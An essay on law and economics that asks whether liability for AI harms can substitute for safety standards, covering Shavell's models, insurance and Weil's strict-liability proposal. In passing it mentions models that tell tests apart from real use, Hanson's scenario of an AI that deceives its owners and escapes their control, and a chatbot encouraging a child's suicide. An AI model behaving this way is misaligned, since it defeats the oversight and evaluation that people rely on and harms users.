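# Liability for AI harms as a substitute for AI safety standards

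## Why liability is proposed in place of safety standards

Liability for AI harms is a legal duty to pay for injury or damage that an artificial intelligence system causes. The duty can fall on the company that trained the system, on a business that uses it (a deployer), or on both. Lawyers call this ex post liability because it takes effect after the harm. The alternative is an ex ante standard, a safety requirement that a company must meet before or during an activity, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Car makers, drug companies and airlines are subject to both. Some people would rely on liability instead of safety standards for frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that senior US officials adopted that position in 2026.

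### The missing test

A law can require companies to meet a safety standard only if that standard exists. The European Union's AI Act, the first broad law on AI, left standards bodies to define the tests a system must pass. Pouget (2023), in *EU’s AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards That Do Not Exist*, argued that there were no such tests for these bodies to write down. When a Tesla on autopilot missed a stop sign, for example, no test existed that would have shown its engineers the car was unsafe. The US standards agency NIST was drafting its own framework at the time, but for the gravest risks it only advised companies to develop, plan and document their responses.

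*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) explains why a safety test for AI is so hard to devise. Crash tests work because physics lets a regulator predict the results of many crashes from one. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers in a collision at 56 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. Deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, has no comparable theory. A model learns whatever patterns in its training data improve its output, and nobody can list them. The paper gives the example of a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the regulator's test contains the word "help" and no safe one does, a toy that refuses any sentence containing "help" will get a perfect score, but it may still explain bomb-building to a child who asks without using that word.

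This argument is somewhat overstated. Regulators approve drugs whose side effects nobody can fully explain, and a large sample of ordinary use does give some evidence of how often a model fails in ordinary use. It is harder to test for rare failures, new situations and people trying to make the model misbehave, which would cause the worst harm. Testing also has a problem that car makers never faced. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey with over 100 expert contributors, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

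The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) that governments can seldom demand a technical solution until research on it has made some progress.

### Deciding who pays instead of what to do

Liability avoids the problem of the missing test. The law determines who pays for the harm and leaves the choice of precautions to the developer. A company that expects to pay has a reason to look for the cheapest ways of preventing harm, including ways that no official has thought of. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil makes a strong version of this case. He argues that frontier developers know the abilities and weaknesses of their systems far better than any regulator does, and he sees no set of rules that would ensure safety, short of a global ban on models above some level of capability. Liability also doesn't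 require legislators to agree on how dangerous AI is, because a company whose systems turn out to be harmless pays nothing.

In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell argued that the choice between liability and regulation should depend partly on who knows more about a risk. But liability can also affect how much a developer learns, because a company that investigates a danger and writes down what it finds produces evidence for a future plaintiff. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason to investigate and disclose less, even though society depends on them to discover what their models can do. He calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

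### What the law means by liability

Tort law lets people sue for injuries that are not breaches of contract. In the United States, judges make most of it case by case, and each state has its own version. It can apply to a new technology without a new statute. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), everyone, including AI developers, already has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property.

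Under negligence, a defendant pays only if they took less than reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while texting is liable, but a sober, attentive driver within the speed limit who hits a cyclist swerving out from behind a parked van probably is not. The level of precaution a court requires is called the standard of care. Judges and juries determine it by looking at earlier cases, safety statutes, expert opinion and industry practice.

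Strict liability applies regardless of how careful the defendant was. If a company blasts rock with dynamite and rubble hits a passer-by, the company pays, even if it laid the charge carefully. Courts apply this rule to activities they consider abnormally dangerous (roughly, those that are uncommon and can do great harm even when done carefully), and they rarely add new activities to this category.

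Product liability makes the makers of defective products responsible for the harm those products cause. If a toaster with faulty wiring starts a kitchen fire, the owner must show that the toaster was defective, but often not that its maker was careless. People call this branch of law strict, but it mixes strict rules with negligence-like ones, and the mix varies by state. Whether product liability applies to AI is unsettled. Haykel (2025) notes in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that US jurisdictions have typically treated stand-alone software as a service rather than a product.

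A defendant who loses pays compensatory damages, which cover the victim's losses, such as the burnt kitchen or the cyclist's hospital bills and lost wages. A court can add punitive damages to punish or deter. The toaster's maker might face them if it had known about the wiring for years and hidden the complaints.

Ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law, according to Ramakrishnan. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that this will change soon because he thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on an industry they regard as socially useful.

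### How much care is reasonable

The best-known answer comes from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody called them because the barge's attendant had gone ashore the evening before. The court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board.

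Hand answered that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

He gave no figures for any of them. He pointed to the short January days, the wartime traffic and the constant shifting of barges, and held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

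With numbers it works like this. A delivery company's vans each have a 3 in 1,000 chance per year of a crash that costs other people $400,000. Regular brake checks cost $300 per van per year and cut the chance to 1 in 1,000. The checks prevent an expected loss of 0.002 × $400,000 = $800, which is more than $300, so a company that skips them is negligent. An automatic braking system would remove the remaining risk at a cost of $1,000 per van per year. That risk is worth only 0.001 × $400,000 = $400, so the company may leave the system out. (P in the formula is then the part of the risk that the precaution removes.)

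Under negligence, a company that does its brake checks pays nothing for the crashes that still happen. Under strict liability it pays for all of them, about $400 per van per year. It would still buy the brake checks and reject the braking system, because the costs and benefits of each are the same under both rules. In a negligence case the court has to judge the precaution, while under strict liability the company does so privately and the court only has to establish who caused the harm and what it cost. The extra $400 also gives the company a reason to consider whether it needs so many vans, which negligence courts rarely ask. Weil observes that after a crash they ask whether an SUV driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have been enough.

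A court applying Hand's test to a frontier model would lack the same knowledge that the writers of standards lacked. If a developer could hold the model back for another six months of testing, the burden would be mostly lost revenue, which an accountant could estimate. But the harm could be anything from an emptied bank account to an epidemic, and nobody has a reliable figure for its probability or for how much six more months of testing would reduce it.

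### Three claims that people run together

The first claim, which few people in the debate dispute, is that AI companies should be liable in court for the damage they do. Existing law already handles small, clear losses. Haykel recounts how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip, and how a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible in 2024.

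The claim that liability should be strict is more contested. Weil supports it, as does the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), which outlines model legislation for frontier developers and compares catastrophic AI risk to the dangers the law has long treated as abnormal. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence. He argues that much of the benefit of a powerful model goes to people who never pay the developer for it, so a developer that is liable for all of the harm but collects only part of the benefit may hold back useful models.

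The third claim, that liability makes standards unnecessary, doesn't follow from either of the other two. One can want safety rules alongside either strict liability or negligence. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) objects to the slide from "companies should pay" to "so we need no regulation". He finds it in remarks by the investor Joe Lonsdale that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, passed on with approval. Senator Josh Hawley had raised the idea at a Senate hearing in May 2023, when he complained that agencies end up under the control of the industries they oversee and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus, who was testifying, replied that litigation can take a decade or more and that the existing laws had gaps. By 2026, according to Marcus, Hawley wanted both liability and regulation.

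Ramakrishnan has also changed his position. In a September 2024 newspaper article, he argued for building on tort law on the grounds that safety science was young, highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, and detailed regulation might be premature. He withdrew this argument in a later article, writing that the science is still young but the dangerous capabilities are now emerging.

Marcus often cites aviation, which has liability and regulation at every level, and its example shows that the two can coexist. It doesn't establish that a regulator could write an AI equivalent of the airworthiness test, and Stanovsky and colleagues think analogies with cars and drugs mislead people on this point. The lack of such a test is a good argument against standards that certify a model as safe, but a much weaker one against standards that require a company to keep records, monitor its systems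 in use, or let outsiders check how it investigates risks. Pouget, though pessimistic about testing, expected rules on monitoring and documentation to be invaluable for weeding out problem systems.

### Where liability might fail

Whether liability can replace standards depends on how well it handles three problems, one of which is harm too large for anyone to pay for. A company with $50 billion loses the same $50 billion whether the damage comes to $100 billion or $10 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent the larger disaster than the smaller. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it owns too little to pay what a court may order. Weil accepts that an AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its maker and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, and he calls such harm uninsurable. Strict liability does not help by itself, because it widens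 the duty to pay without increasing the money available. Ramakrishnan sees another danger between a disaster and the verdict, when a developer that expects to go bankrupt has little left to lose and might rush ahead with something riskier in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Some harm cannot be undone by compensation. Courts regularly award damages for deaths, but the money does not bring anyone back, and after human extinction there would be no plaintiffs or courts. Liability also improves safety partly by trial and error, as companies learn from earlier accidents and lawsuits what to avoid, and this works poorly for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Stanovsky and colleagues expect governments that cannot guarantee safety in advance to fall back on tort law and penalties, and they cite thalidomide as a warning of the harm that can result. The drug, sold for morning sickness,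 caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants before the United States adopted stricter testing rules.

The remaining problem is the lack of a standard of care. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims over software because nobody can readily say what careful development consists of. So a judge and jury must decide after an injury what regulators could not decide in advance. Their task is easier in one respect, because they need to decide only whether a particular company should have taken a particular precaution, not define safety for every model. But Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and that the vast majority of viable claims settle before a court has ruled on what reasonable care required.

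## Economic models of liability and regulation, and tests of them

Much of the debate over AI liability uses Steven Shavell's framework. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), published in a law journal the following year, he argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the danger, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. He thought societies had broadly chosen sensibly by leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and controlling major hazards to health and the environment through direct rules.

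### Shavell's four determinants

**Knowledge.** A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), gives the example of someone chopping down a tree in their backyard. They can see which way it leans and how close the neighbour's garage is, but no safety agency could know this about every tree in the country. By contrast, everyone knows the danger of speeding past a school, so a speed limit can deal with it. Officials may know more than the people creating a risk if assessing it requires epidemiologists or ecologists.

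Frontier AI resembles the tree in this respect. Ramakrishnan cites a Stanford report that industry produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025. He adds that former employees of the leading developers founded and largely staff many of the independent groups that test models, and that these groups depend on the developers for access. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the opacity of AI development makes it difficult or impossible for outsiders to check companies' safety claims.

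But a developer can know more than the regulator and still not know the risk. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that regulators must estimate the risk too, and are worse placed to do so than a jury, which can study how a particular system failed. Studying the failure helps the jury set damages, but the developer must choose its precautions before the failure happens. Some rules, such as a duty to disclose test results, would also give the regulator more information.

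**Ability to pay.** Shavell's examples of harm that can exceed the injurer's assets include dam collapses, nuclear accidents and asbestos, and he noted that the problem often arises even with large firms. This is a reason to favour regulation for AI catastrophes, but not for small harms such as a chatbot misstating a refund policy. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a developer might also pay less than it could afford, because judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms on the grounds that full liability would be unfair or bad for society.

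Victims may not sue if they can't trace the harm to its source, if it appears only years later, or if each has lost too little to bother. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Kaminski, in *The Developing Law of AI*, adds that some AI harms are still only risks of future injury, which are hard to sue over.

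Weil is more optimistic. Nobody can trace a flood to one power station's carbon emissions, but he expects AI harms to be more concentrated and easier to attribute to particular systems and companies. That seems right when a family has the transcript of a relative's conversations with a chatbot. It is less convincing when a password is stolen, and Weil describes a chain of events that no court could follow, in which Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and OpenAI's rushed system hurts someone. He also warns in *The limits of liability* (2024) that victims may struggle to collect from a foreign developer with few assets in their country.

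A liability system has low administrative costs until someone gets hurt, while a regulator has to pay its inspectors whether or not anything goes wrong. Shavell regarded this as an underlying advantage of liability. This advantage probably matters less for frontier AI than for tree-felling, because there are only a handful of developers to inspect and they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Lawsuits over how a company trained a model would also require both sides to hire expensive experts.

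### The judgment-proof problem in numbers

These considerations pull in different directions, and Shavell's formal model shows how they combine. A company chooses how much to spend on care, x. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each dollar achieves less than the one before. An accident causes harm h. Society does best when the company minimises

x + p(x) × h,

which means spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. This is Learned Hand's test applied one dollar at a time. But the company pays only if someone sues, which happens with probability q, and it cannot pay more than its assets, y. So it minimises

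x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller.

Suppose a hypothetical developer has $50 billion in assets and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. A precaution that costs $300 million a year would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm from $1 billion a year to $500 million. Society would gain $200 million a year on net. But the developer can lose only $50 billion, so even if victims are certain to sue, its own expected loss falls only from $50 million a year to $25 million. Because that saving is less than the cost of the precaution, the developer does not take it.

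The developer would need $600 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself. If the chance of a lawsuit were only 50%, no amount of assets would be enough, because even a company that could pay the full $1 trillion would save only $250 million, less than the precaution costs.

Liability has some effect here, because under strict liability the developer would buy the precaution if it cost less than $25 million. Negligence would work slightly better if the developer knew that the court would require this precaution and nothing more. The developer could then take it and escape liability even for the catastrophes that still happened, saving the full $50 million. Ramakrishnan also expects insolvency to be less of a problem under negligence, though still a severe one.

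The $50 billion should include everything the owners stand to lose, such as future profits, so a developer's market value is a better measure than the money in its accounts. Executives would lose their reputations too, and Ramakrishnan cites evidence that the reputational damage from lawsuits deters companies more than the payments do. But a chief executive whose career would end after a $100 billion disaster has little more to lose from a $1 trillion one.

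Weil would use punitive damages in smaller cases to address harms too large for a company to pay for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats such harms as the textbook case for compulsory insurance, because a company that could never pay for them has no reason to buy cover voluntarily.

### Why Shavell favours using both

Regulation has a different weakness in Shavell's model. The regulator knows the range of harm that companies might cause but not how dangerous each one is, so it has to set the same standard for all of them. Its best option is the level of care that suits a company of average dangerousness. Safer companies then spend too much on care, and more dangerous ones too little.

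Shavell's numerical example has companies that could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, with every amount equally common. Ideal spending on care runs from about $69 for the least dangerous company to about $92 for the most dangerous. If the regulator acts alone, its best standard requires every company to spend $86.12 on care. He then varied how much companies could pay and how likely victims were to sue.

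| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better method if used alone | Best standard if used with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

When companies have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best policy is to keep liability and add a standard of only $70. The standard affects only the few companies that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because the threat of lawsuits already leads the others to spend more than $70. The regulator can therefore set the standard below $86.12 without making the more dangerous companies less careful. Lowering it mostly saves the safest companies from wasting money, whereas without liability it would make every company less careful.

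A company with $60,000 in assets and an even chance of being sued for an accident expects to pay at most $30,000 for it. Liability would therefore lead even the most dangerous company to spend only about $80 on precautions. The standard already requires more than that, so adding liability doesn't make any company spend more.

Shavell finds that, in general, combining liability with regulation is best when liability is imperfect but still reasonably strong. If every company could pay in full and every victim sued, liability alone would be ideal. If companies could pay very little or victims rarely sued, regulation alone would work just as well as the combination.

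How much liability adds to a safety standard can depend on the size of the harm, which complicates the usual lesson that using both is better than using one. A developer that owns $50 billion and might cause $1 trillion of harm is less able to pay for it than the companies in the bottom row, so in Shavell's model liability would add nothing to a well-chosen standard. For everyday harms, the same developer belongs near the top, because it can easily pay. Shavell's model doesn't cover both cases at once, because it gives each company only one possible size of accident, whereas a frontier AI system could cause anything from a lost refund to an epidemic.

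The model also assumes that the regulator knows how much each precaution reduces the risk, which AI regulators don't know. If they might set the standard too low, lawsuits could still be useful as a backstop. The model leaves out the benefit of compensating victims, which is a good reason to keep liability even where it deters nobody.

Shavell also considered a part of the harm that only the regulator can observe. If this part is as large as companies expect, the best standard alongside liability in his example is $70. If it is twice as large, the standard should rise to $81. If it is zero, companies are already too careful and the regulator should not set a standard. A government might be in the second position if it had secret intelligence about terrorists' interest in AI that developers lacked.

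### When companies cannot predict the court

In Shavell's model, a company that gets sued knows that it will have to pay. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) studies negligence without that certainty. The company in this paper can pay for all the harm and always faces a lawsuit, but, like AI developers, it doesn't know how much care the court will demand.

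Extra care benefits such a company in two ways. It prevents accidents, though the company values this only to the extent that it expects to pay for them. It also makes a court less likely to find the company negligent, which could save it the entire damages bill. Together, these benefits can be larger or smaller than the benefit to society, depending on how uncertain the company is.

Suppose the ideal amount of care costs a company $60 million. At that level, accidents still cause an expected $20 million of harm, and another $1 million of care would prevent $1 million of it. Suppose also that the company expects the court to require between $55 million and $65 million of care, with every figure equally likely. If it spends $60 million, it has a 50% chance of losing in court, so preventing another $1 million of harm saves it an expected $0.5 million. But the extra care also cuts its chance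 of losing by 10 percentage points, which saves it another $2 million. The company will therefore spend more than the ideal amount.

Now suppose that the court might require anything from $10 million to $110 million. Preventing the harm is still worth $0.5 million to the company, but the extra care cuts its chance of losing by only one percentage point, which is worth $0.2 million. The total of $0.7 million is less than the cost of the extra care, so the company spends too little.

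Kolstad and colleagues gave car accidents as an example of low uncertainty and genetic engineering as one of high uncertainty. They reasoned that courts dealing with the first accidents from a new technology would struggle to say what the right precautions had been. Frontier AI is in a similar position today, so their model suggests that negligence liability alone will produce too little care.

A modest safety rule can correct this. Suppose the law requires every company to spend at least $40 million. The company then knows that the court will require between $40 million and $110 million, so its chance of losing if it spends $60 million rises from 50% to about 71%. At that level, an extra $1 million of care saves it about $0.71 million by preventing harm and $0.29 million by lowering its chance of losing, or $1 million in total. The company therefore spends the ideal $60 million, although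 the rule requires only $40 million. If the rule required the full $60 million, the company would spend more than that, because the court might still require more.

This is encouraging for AI regulation, since a regulator who can't define adequate safety might still be able to identify some clearly inadequate practices. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in negligence cases, so a minimum standard could emerge without legislation. But companies that help write such standards have an obvious reason to keep them low.

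The result depends on companies seeing the rule as a minimum. If they thought compliance would protect them in court, they would stop at $40 million. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that US courts typically treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient, unless a legislature has decided otherwise. A rule also does harm if companies are already too careful, because it makes them even more careful.

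Strict liability would also avoid the problem, because the court does not have to assess the company's care (Shavell 2005, *Liability for Accidents*). Kolstad and colleagues' argument therefore applies to relying on negligence alone, but not to Weil's proposal to rely mainly on strict liability.

### When courts blame careful companies

Courts' mistakes can also discourage useful activity. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, give the example of a nuclear power plant whose design might be safe in one place but need extra precautions where earthquakes are more likely. After an accident, a court can tell whether the owner took those precautions, but it may misjudge whether the plant needed them.

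Suppose a plant on safe ground would earn its owner $8 million and bring other people $40 million in benefits, such as cleaner air. Its expected accident costs are $20 million, and no precaution would reduce them. The plant is worth building because its net benefit is $28 million. But if courts would wrongly blame the owner after half of all accidents, nobody would build it, because the owner would expect to pay $10 million in damages, more than the plant would earn.

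A regulator could solve this by inspecting the site in advance and declaring the plant safe. If the regulator never mistakes an unsafe plant for a safe one, Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that its approval should end the owner's liability for negligence. If it does make such mistakes, they would still end liability if even an unsafe plant without precautions would do more good than harm. Otherwise they would reduce damages but not abolish them, to discourage some unsafe plants without deterring safe ones. They suggest that full protection from liability might suit some drugs with very large benefits, but not cars or aeroplanes.

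A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it has met stated conditions. The economic case for one assumes that companies capture less than the full benefit of what they do, and that the government cannot subsidise them. Ramakrishnan thinks the first assumption is true of AI developers. Weil rejects the second for AI, pointing out that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars in subsidies. He would rather reward developers for the good they do than excuse them from paying for the harm they cause.

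The bigger obstacle is that the regulator must be able to tell safe systems from unsafe ones. It can make some mistakes, but if it is guessing, its approval protects careless developers as much as careful ones. Whether that is tolerable depends on probabilities that nobody knows. In the earlier example, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1% and the careless developer causes $1 billion of expected harm a year. A popular model might well do more good than that. If the chance were 5%, the expected harm would be $50 billion a year.

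### Evidence from roads and chemical plants

All these models assume that people take more care when they expect to pay for accidents. Changes in American car insurance provide a test. By 1975, 16 states had adopted no-fault systems, under which drivers claim from their own insurer regardless of who caused the crash. These systems generally allow lawsuits only above a threshold.

Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied road deaths in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. The states that limited lawsuits through no-fault laws had also made insurance compulsory, often at the same time, and earlier studies had not separated the effects of the two changes. Cohen and Dehejia separated them by including states that had made insurance compulsory without adopting no-fault. They estimated that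 the limits on lawsuits increased road deaths by about 6%.

They also found that deaths rose as compulsory insurance reduced the number of uninsured drivers. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. It suggests that insurance alone may not solve the judgment-proof problem.

Earlier studies of no-fault laws conflicted. Landes found in 1982 that the laws increased deaths, Zador and Lund found the opposite using more years of data, and two other teams found no significant effect. Cohen and Dehejia explained the disagreement well, but their 6% estimate is still only one from a disputed literature. An effect of roughly that size would be striking because drivers already have a strong reason to avoid crashes that could kill them. Shareholders in an AI company face no comparable danger from most of its mistakes, so the prospect of paying damages may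 matter more to them.

Chemical pollution is a closer comparison because the defendants are companies. Some states' hazardous waste laws made polluters strictly liable, and *Accidents Waiting to Happen* estimates the effect on accidental releases by comparing states and changes over time. States with many spills may be more likely to adopt strict liability, so a simple comparison could make the law look useless or even harmful. After accounting for this, the paper finds that strict liability reduces both the frequency and the severity of releases.

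But the effect varies with company size. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because they had less to lose in court. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, had raised a similar concern about industries where workers may fall ill many years after a dangerous exposure. A large manufacturer can transfer the dangerous work to a small company, which may have closed by the time anyone sues. The transfer doesn't make the work safer, and it can leave victims with nobody to sue who could pay.

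Ringleb and Wiggins tested this with a statistical analysis of small companies entering the US economy between 1967 and 1980, which spans major changes in liability law in the early 1970s. They linked those changes to substantial shifts in the rate at which small corporations entered risky industries. This evidence is indirect, because new companies can appear for other reasons. For example, higher liability costs might raise prices and attract newcomers who don't intend to dodge lawsuits. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* also found that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown, even if some had taken on riskier work.

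Small companies couldn't afford to train frontier models, so frontier developers can't easily transfer that work to them. But the developers could leave the riskiest uses to small deployers, or put dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets and hope that courts would not make the parent company pay.

### From frequent accidents to rare catastrophes

Car crashes killed more than 40,000 Americans a year when Cohen and Dehejia were writing, which gave drivers, insurers and courts plenty of experience and researchers enough data to detect a 6% change in deaths. AI catastrophes provide no comparable experience or data. If five developers each had a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be an 86% chance of none in 30 years. If liability halved the risk, that chance would rise only to 93%, so after 30 years without a catastrophe, researchers still couldn't tell whether liability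 had worked.

The road and pollution studies make it reasonable to expect that AI companies will respond to liability for harms they can afford to pay for. They are much weaker evidence about harms that would bankrupt a company. Ringleb and Wiggins's concern about evasion may apply better to those harms, because the incentive to avoid paying grows with the size of the potential claim.

Liability for everyday harms could still make catastrophes less likely if the same precautions prevent both. Monitoring that catches a user stealing bank details might also catch one trying to make a pathogen. But a company could stop its chatbot giving bad medical advice without getting better at controlling a model that hides what it is doing. Weil concedes that the cheapest ways to prevent ordinary harm might do little to prevent catastrophes, though he sees no strong reason to expect this. The pollution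 study partly supports him, since strict liability made releases less severe as well as less frequent, but chemical companies had many smaller spills to learn from.

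## Gabriel Weil's proposal for strict liability and punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes three changes to US law that would make AI companies pay in advance for the risk of human extinction, since nobody could sue after it happened. Developers of advanced AI would be strictly liable for the harm it causes, and they would have to carry insurance before training or releasing it. In lawsuits over smaller accidents that revealed a risk of something far worse, courts would add punitive damages to cover that risk. This is the most developed case for putting liability at the centre of AI governance.

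Weil described the underlying problem in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. Suppose a new system gives its maker a 50% chance of earning $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The maker's expected earnings are $50 billion. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so the expected harm to 8 billion people is $80 billion. Unless customers also gain a great deal, this is a bad bet for the world, but it looks excellent to the owners because they can lose only their company and their own lives.

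### Hanson's forerunner

The economist Robin Hanson had suggested much of this in a blog post, *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very fast, hides what it is doing, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson was less worried about this than some people, but he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger was real and do little harm if it wasn't. He observed that many things have to go wrong together for the worst to happen, so for every such disaster there should be many near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and gets caught. Owners who had to pay heavily for near misses would also work harder to avoid the disaster.

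Hanson proposed strict liability, compulsory insurance and damages of

D = (M + H) × F^N.

H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers for policymakers to choose. N is how many of these eight conditions contributed to the harm: the AI was improving itself, it acted as an agent, it could do a wide range of tasks, it deliberately deceived people, it greatly changed its values, it fought its owners for control, it stole other people's property, and its owners monitored it negligently. Suppose M is $10 million and F is 3. An AI that does $10 million of harm with three of these conditions present would cost its owner ($10 million + $10 million) × 3³, or $540 million. With all eight present, the owner would pay about $131 billion.

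Hanson quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, as saying that he could see this helping if countries enforced it worldwide. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, also called *foom liability*, one user wrote that he had at first taken the plan for a near-total ban on the most advanced AI. On reflection, he thought it better than a ban and favoured compulsory insurance of $10 billion to $100 billion.

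### Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity

Weil thinks negligence law would let developers off too easily. Suppose OpenAI carries out the usual safety training and testing before it releases a model, and someone then gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run a massive internet scam. Weil expects OpenAI to escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards probably wouldn't hold. The victims would have to identify a precaution that would have prevented their losses, and courts don't usually count delaying a release as a precaution. Product liability has a similar weakness, because a plaintiff who challenges a design generally has to show that a reasonable alternative existed.

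Weil proposes putting frontier AI in the same legal category as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. He told AXRP that training and deploying systems with unpredictable abilities and uncontrollable goals already fits the definition of an abnormally dangerous activity. Judges could classify it that way without a new statute, though he doesn't expect them to unless someone persuades them that the risks are real.

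The "abnormally dangerous" label may not last, because judges consider, among other things, how common an activity is, and Ramakrishnan points out that dangerous capabilities spread quickly. In April 2026, an Anthropic co-founder predicted that openly available Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of the company's newest model within a year and a half. Ramakrishnan also doubts that courts could say which capabilities count. A model that can attack a power grid on its own seems abnormally dangerous, but it's less clear whether a model that finds weaknesses in sophisticated code, or only in simple code, is too. A court could decide only by comparing risks with benefits, as negligence law already does.

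Legislators could avoid this problem by drawing a somewhat arbitrary line, as they do with speed limits. They would still face Ramakrishnan's objection that strict liability discourages useful models, such as one that helps many companies fix their software but also helps a few criminals break into it.

Ramakrishnan would instead make negligence easier to prove. If a chatbot encouraged a child to commit suicide, the family could take the case to a jury based on that behaviour alone, without expert evidence of what the developer did wrong. This would help victims of obvious malfunctions. But the developer could still win by convincing the jury that it had taken reasonable care, and Weil is most concerned about cases in which reasonable care isn't enough to prevent harm.

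In 2024, when California was considering a safety bill, Anthropic told legislators that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this contributed to the disaster. Weil objected that nobody has solved the technical problem of making AI safe, so a company could follow best practice and still release something very dangerous. He wanted the company to have a financial reason to wait until best practice improved.

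The law professor Mark Geistfeld raises a different problem in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026). He argues that strict liability would greatly increase duplicated insurance. For example, a patient with health insurance would pay again for cover against the same injury through the price of AI services. If strict liability made AI only slightly safer, the people it was meant to protect could be worse off. That is a good reason to be cautious about strict liability for everyday injuries, but it has little bearing on catastrophes, which ordinary insurance doesn't cover well.

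### Insurance before deployment

Under Weil's plan, a regulator would use tests of a model's dangerous capabilities to estimate the most harm the model could do. The company would need liability insurance for that amount, or enough capital to cover it, before releasing the model. A similar requirement could apply before training. A company without enough capital couldn't release the model if no insurer would sell it a policy it could afford.

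Requiring liability insurance would make more money available to victims and give someone outside the company a say in whether to proceed. Van der Merwe and colleagues warned that the companies most eager to release their models may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and the threat of future lawsuits does little to restrain a company that doesn't believe it will cause harm. On the AXRP podcast, Weil gave the example of Meta, where the prominent researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity's existence. An insurer that disagreed with LeCun would charge Meta more or refuse to cover it.

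Weil admits that this is "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. It also brings back the problem of the missing test, because an official must judge before release how much damage a model could do. In the interview, he rejected a tax on dangerous AI for a similar reason. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but two AI models of the same size can differ greatly in danger, and nobody can reliably tell at release which is worse. The official's task is somewhat easier under the insurance plan, since it requires estimating only the size of the worst case, but the insurer must still estimate its probability.

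The worst case for some models would be extinction, so the insurance requirement cannot exceed what insurers will cover. Weil told AXRP that existing policies seem to reach about $10 billion, enough to compensate for about 1,000 deaths, although he assumed a limit of $1 trillion in his paper. He would begin with a low limit and raise it when a company showed that it could buy more coverage. Punitive damages would address the risk of harms above the limit.

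### Paying for what could have happened

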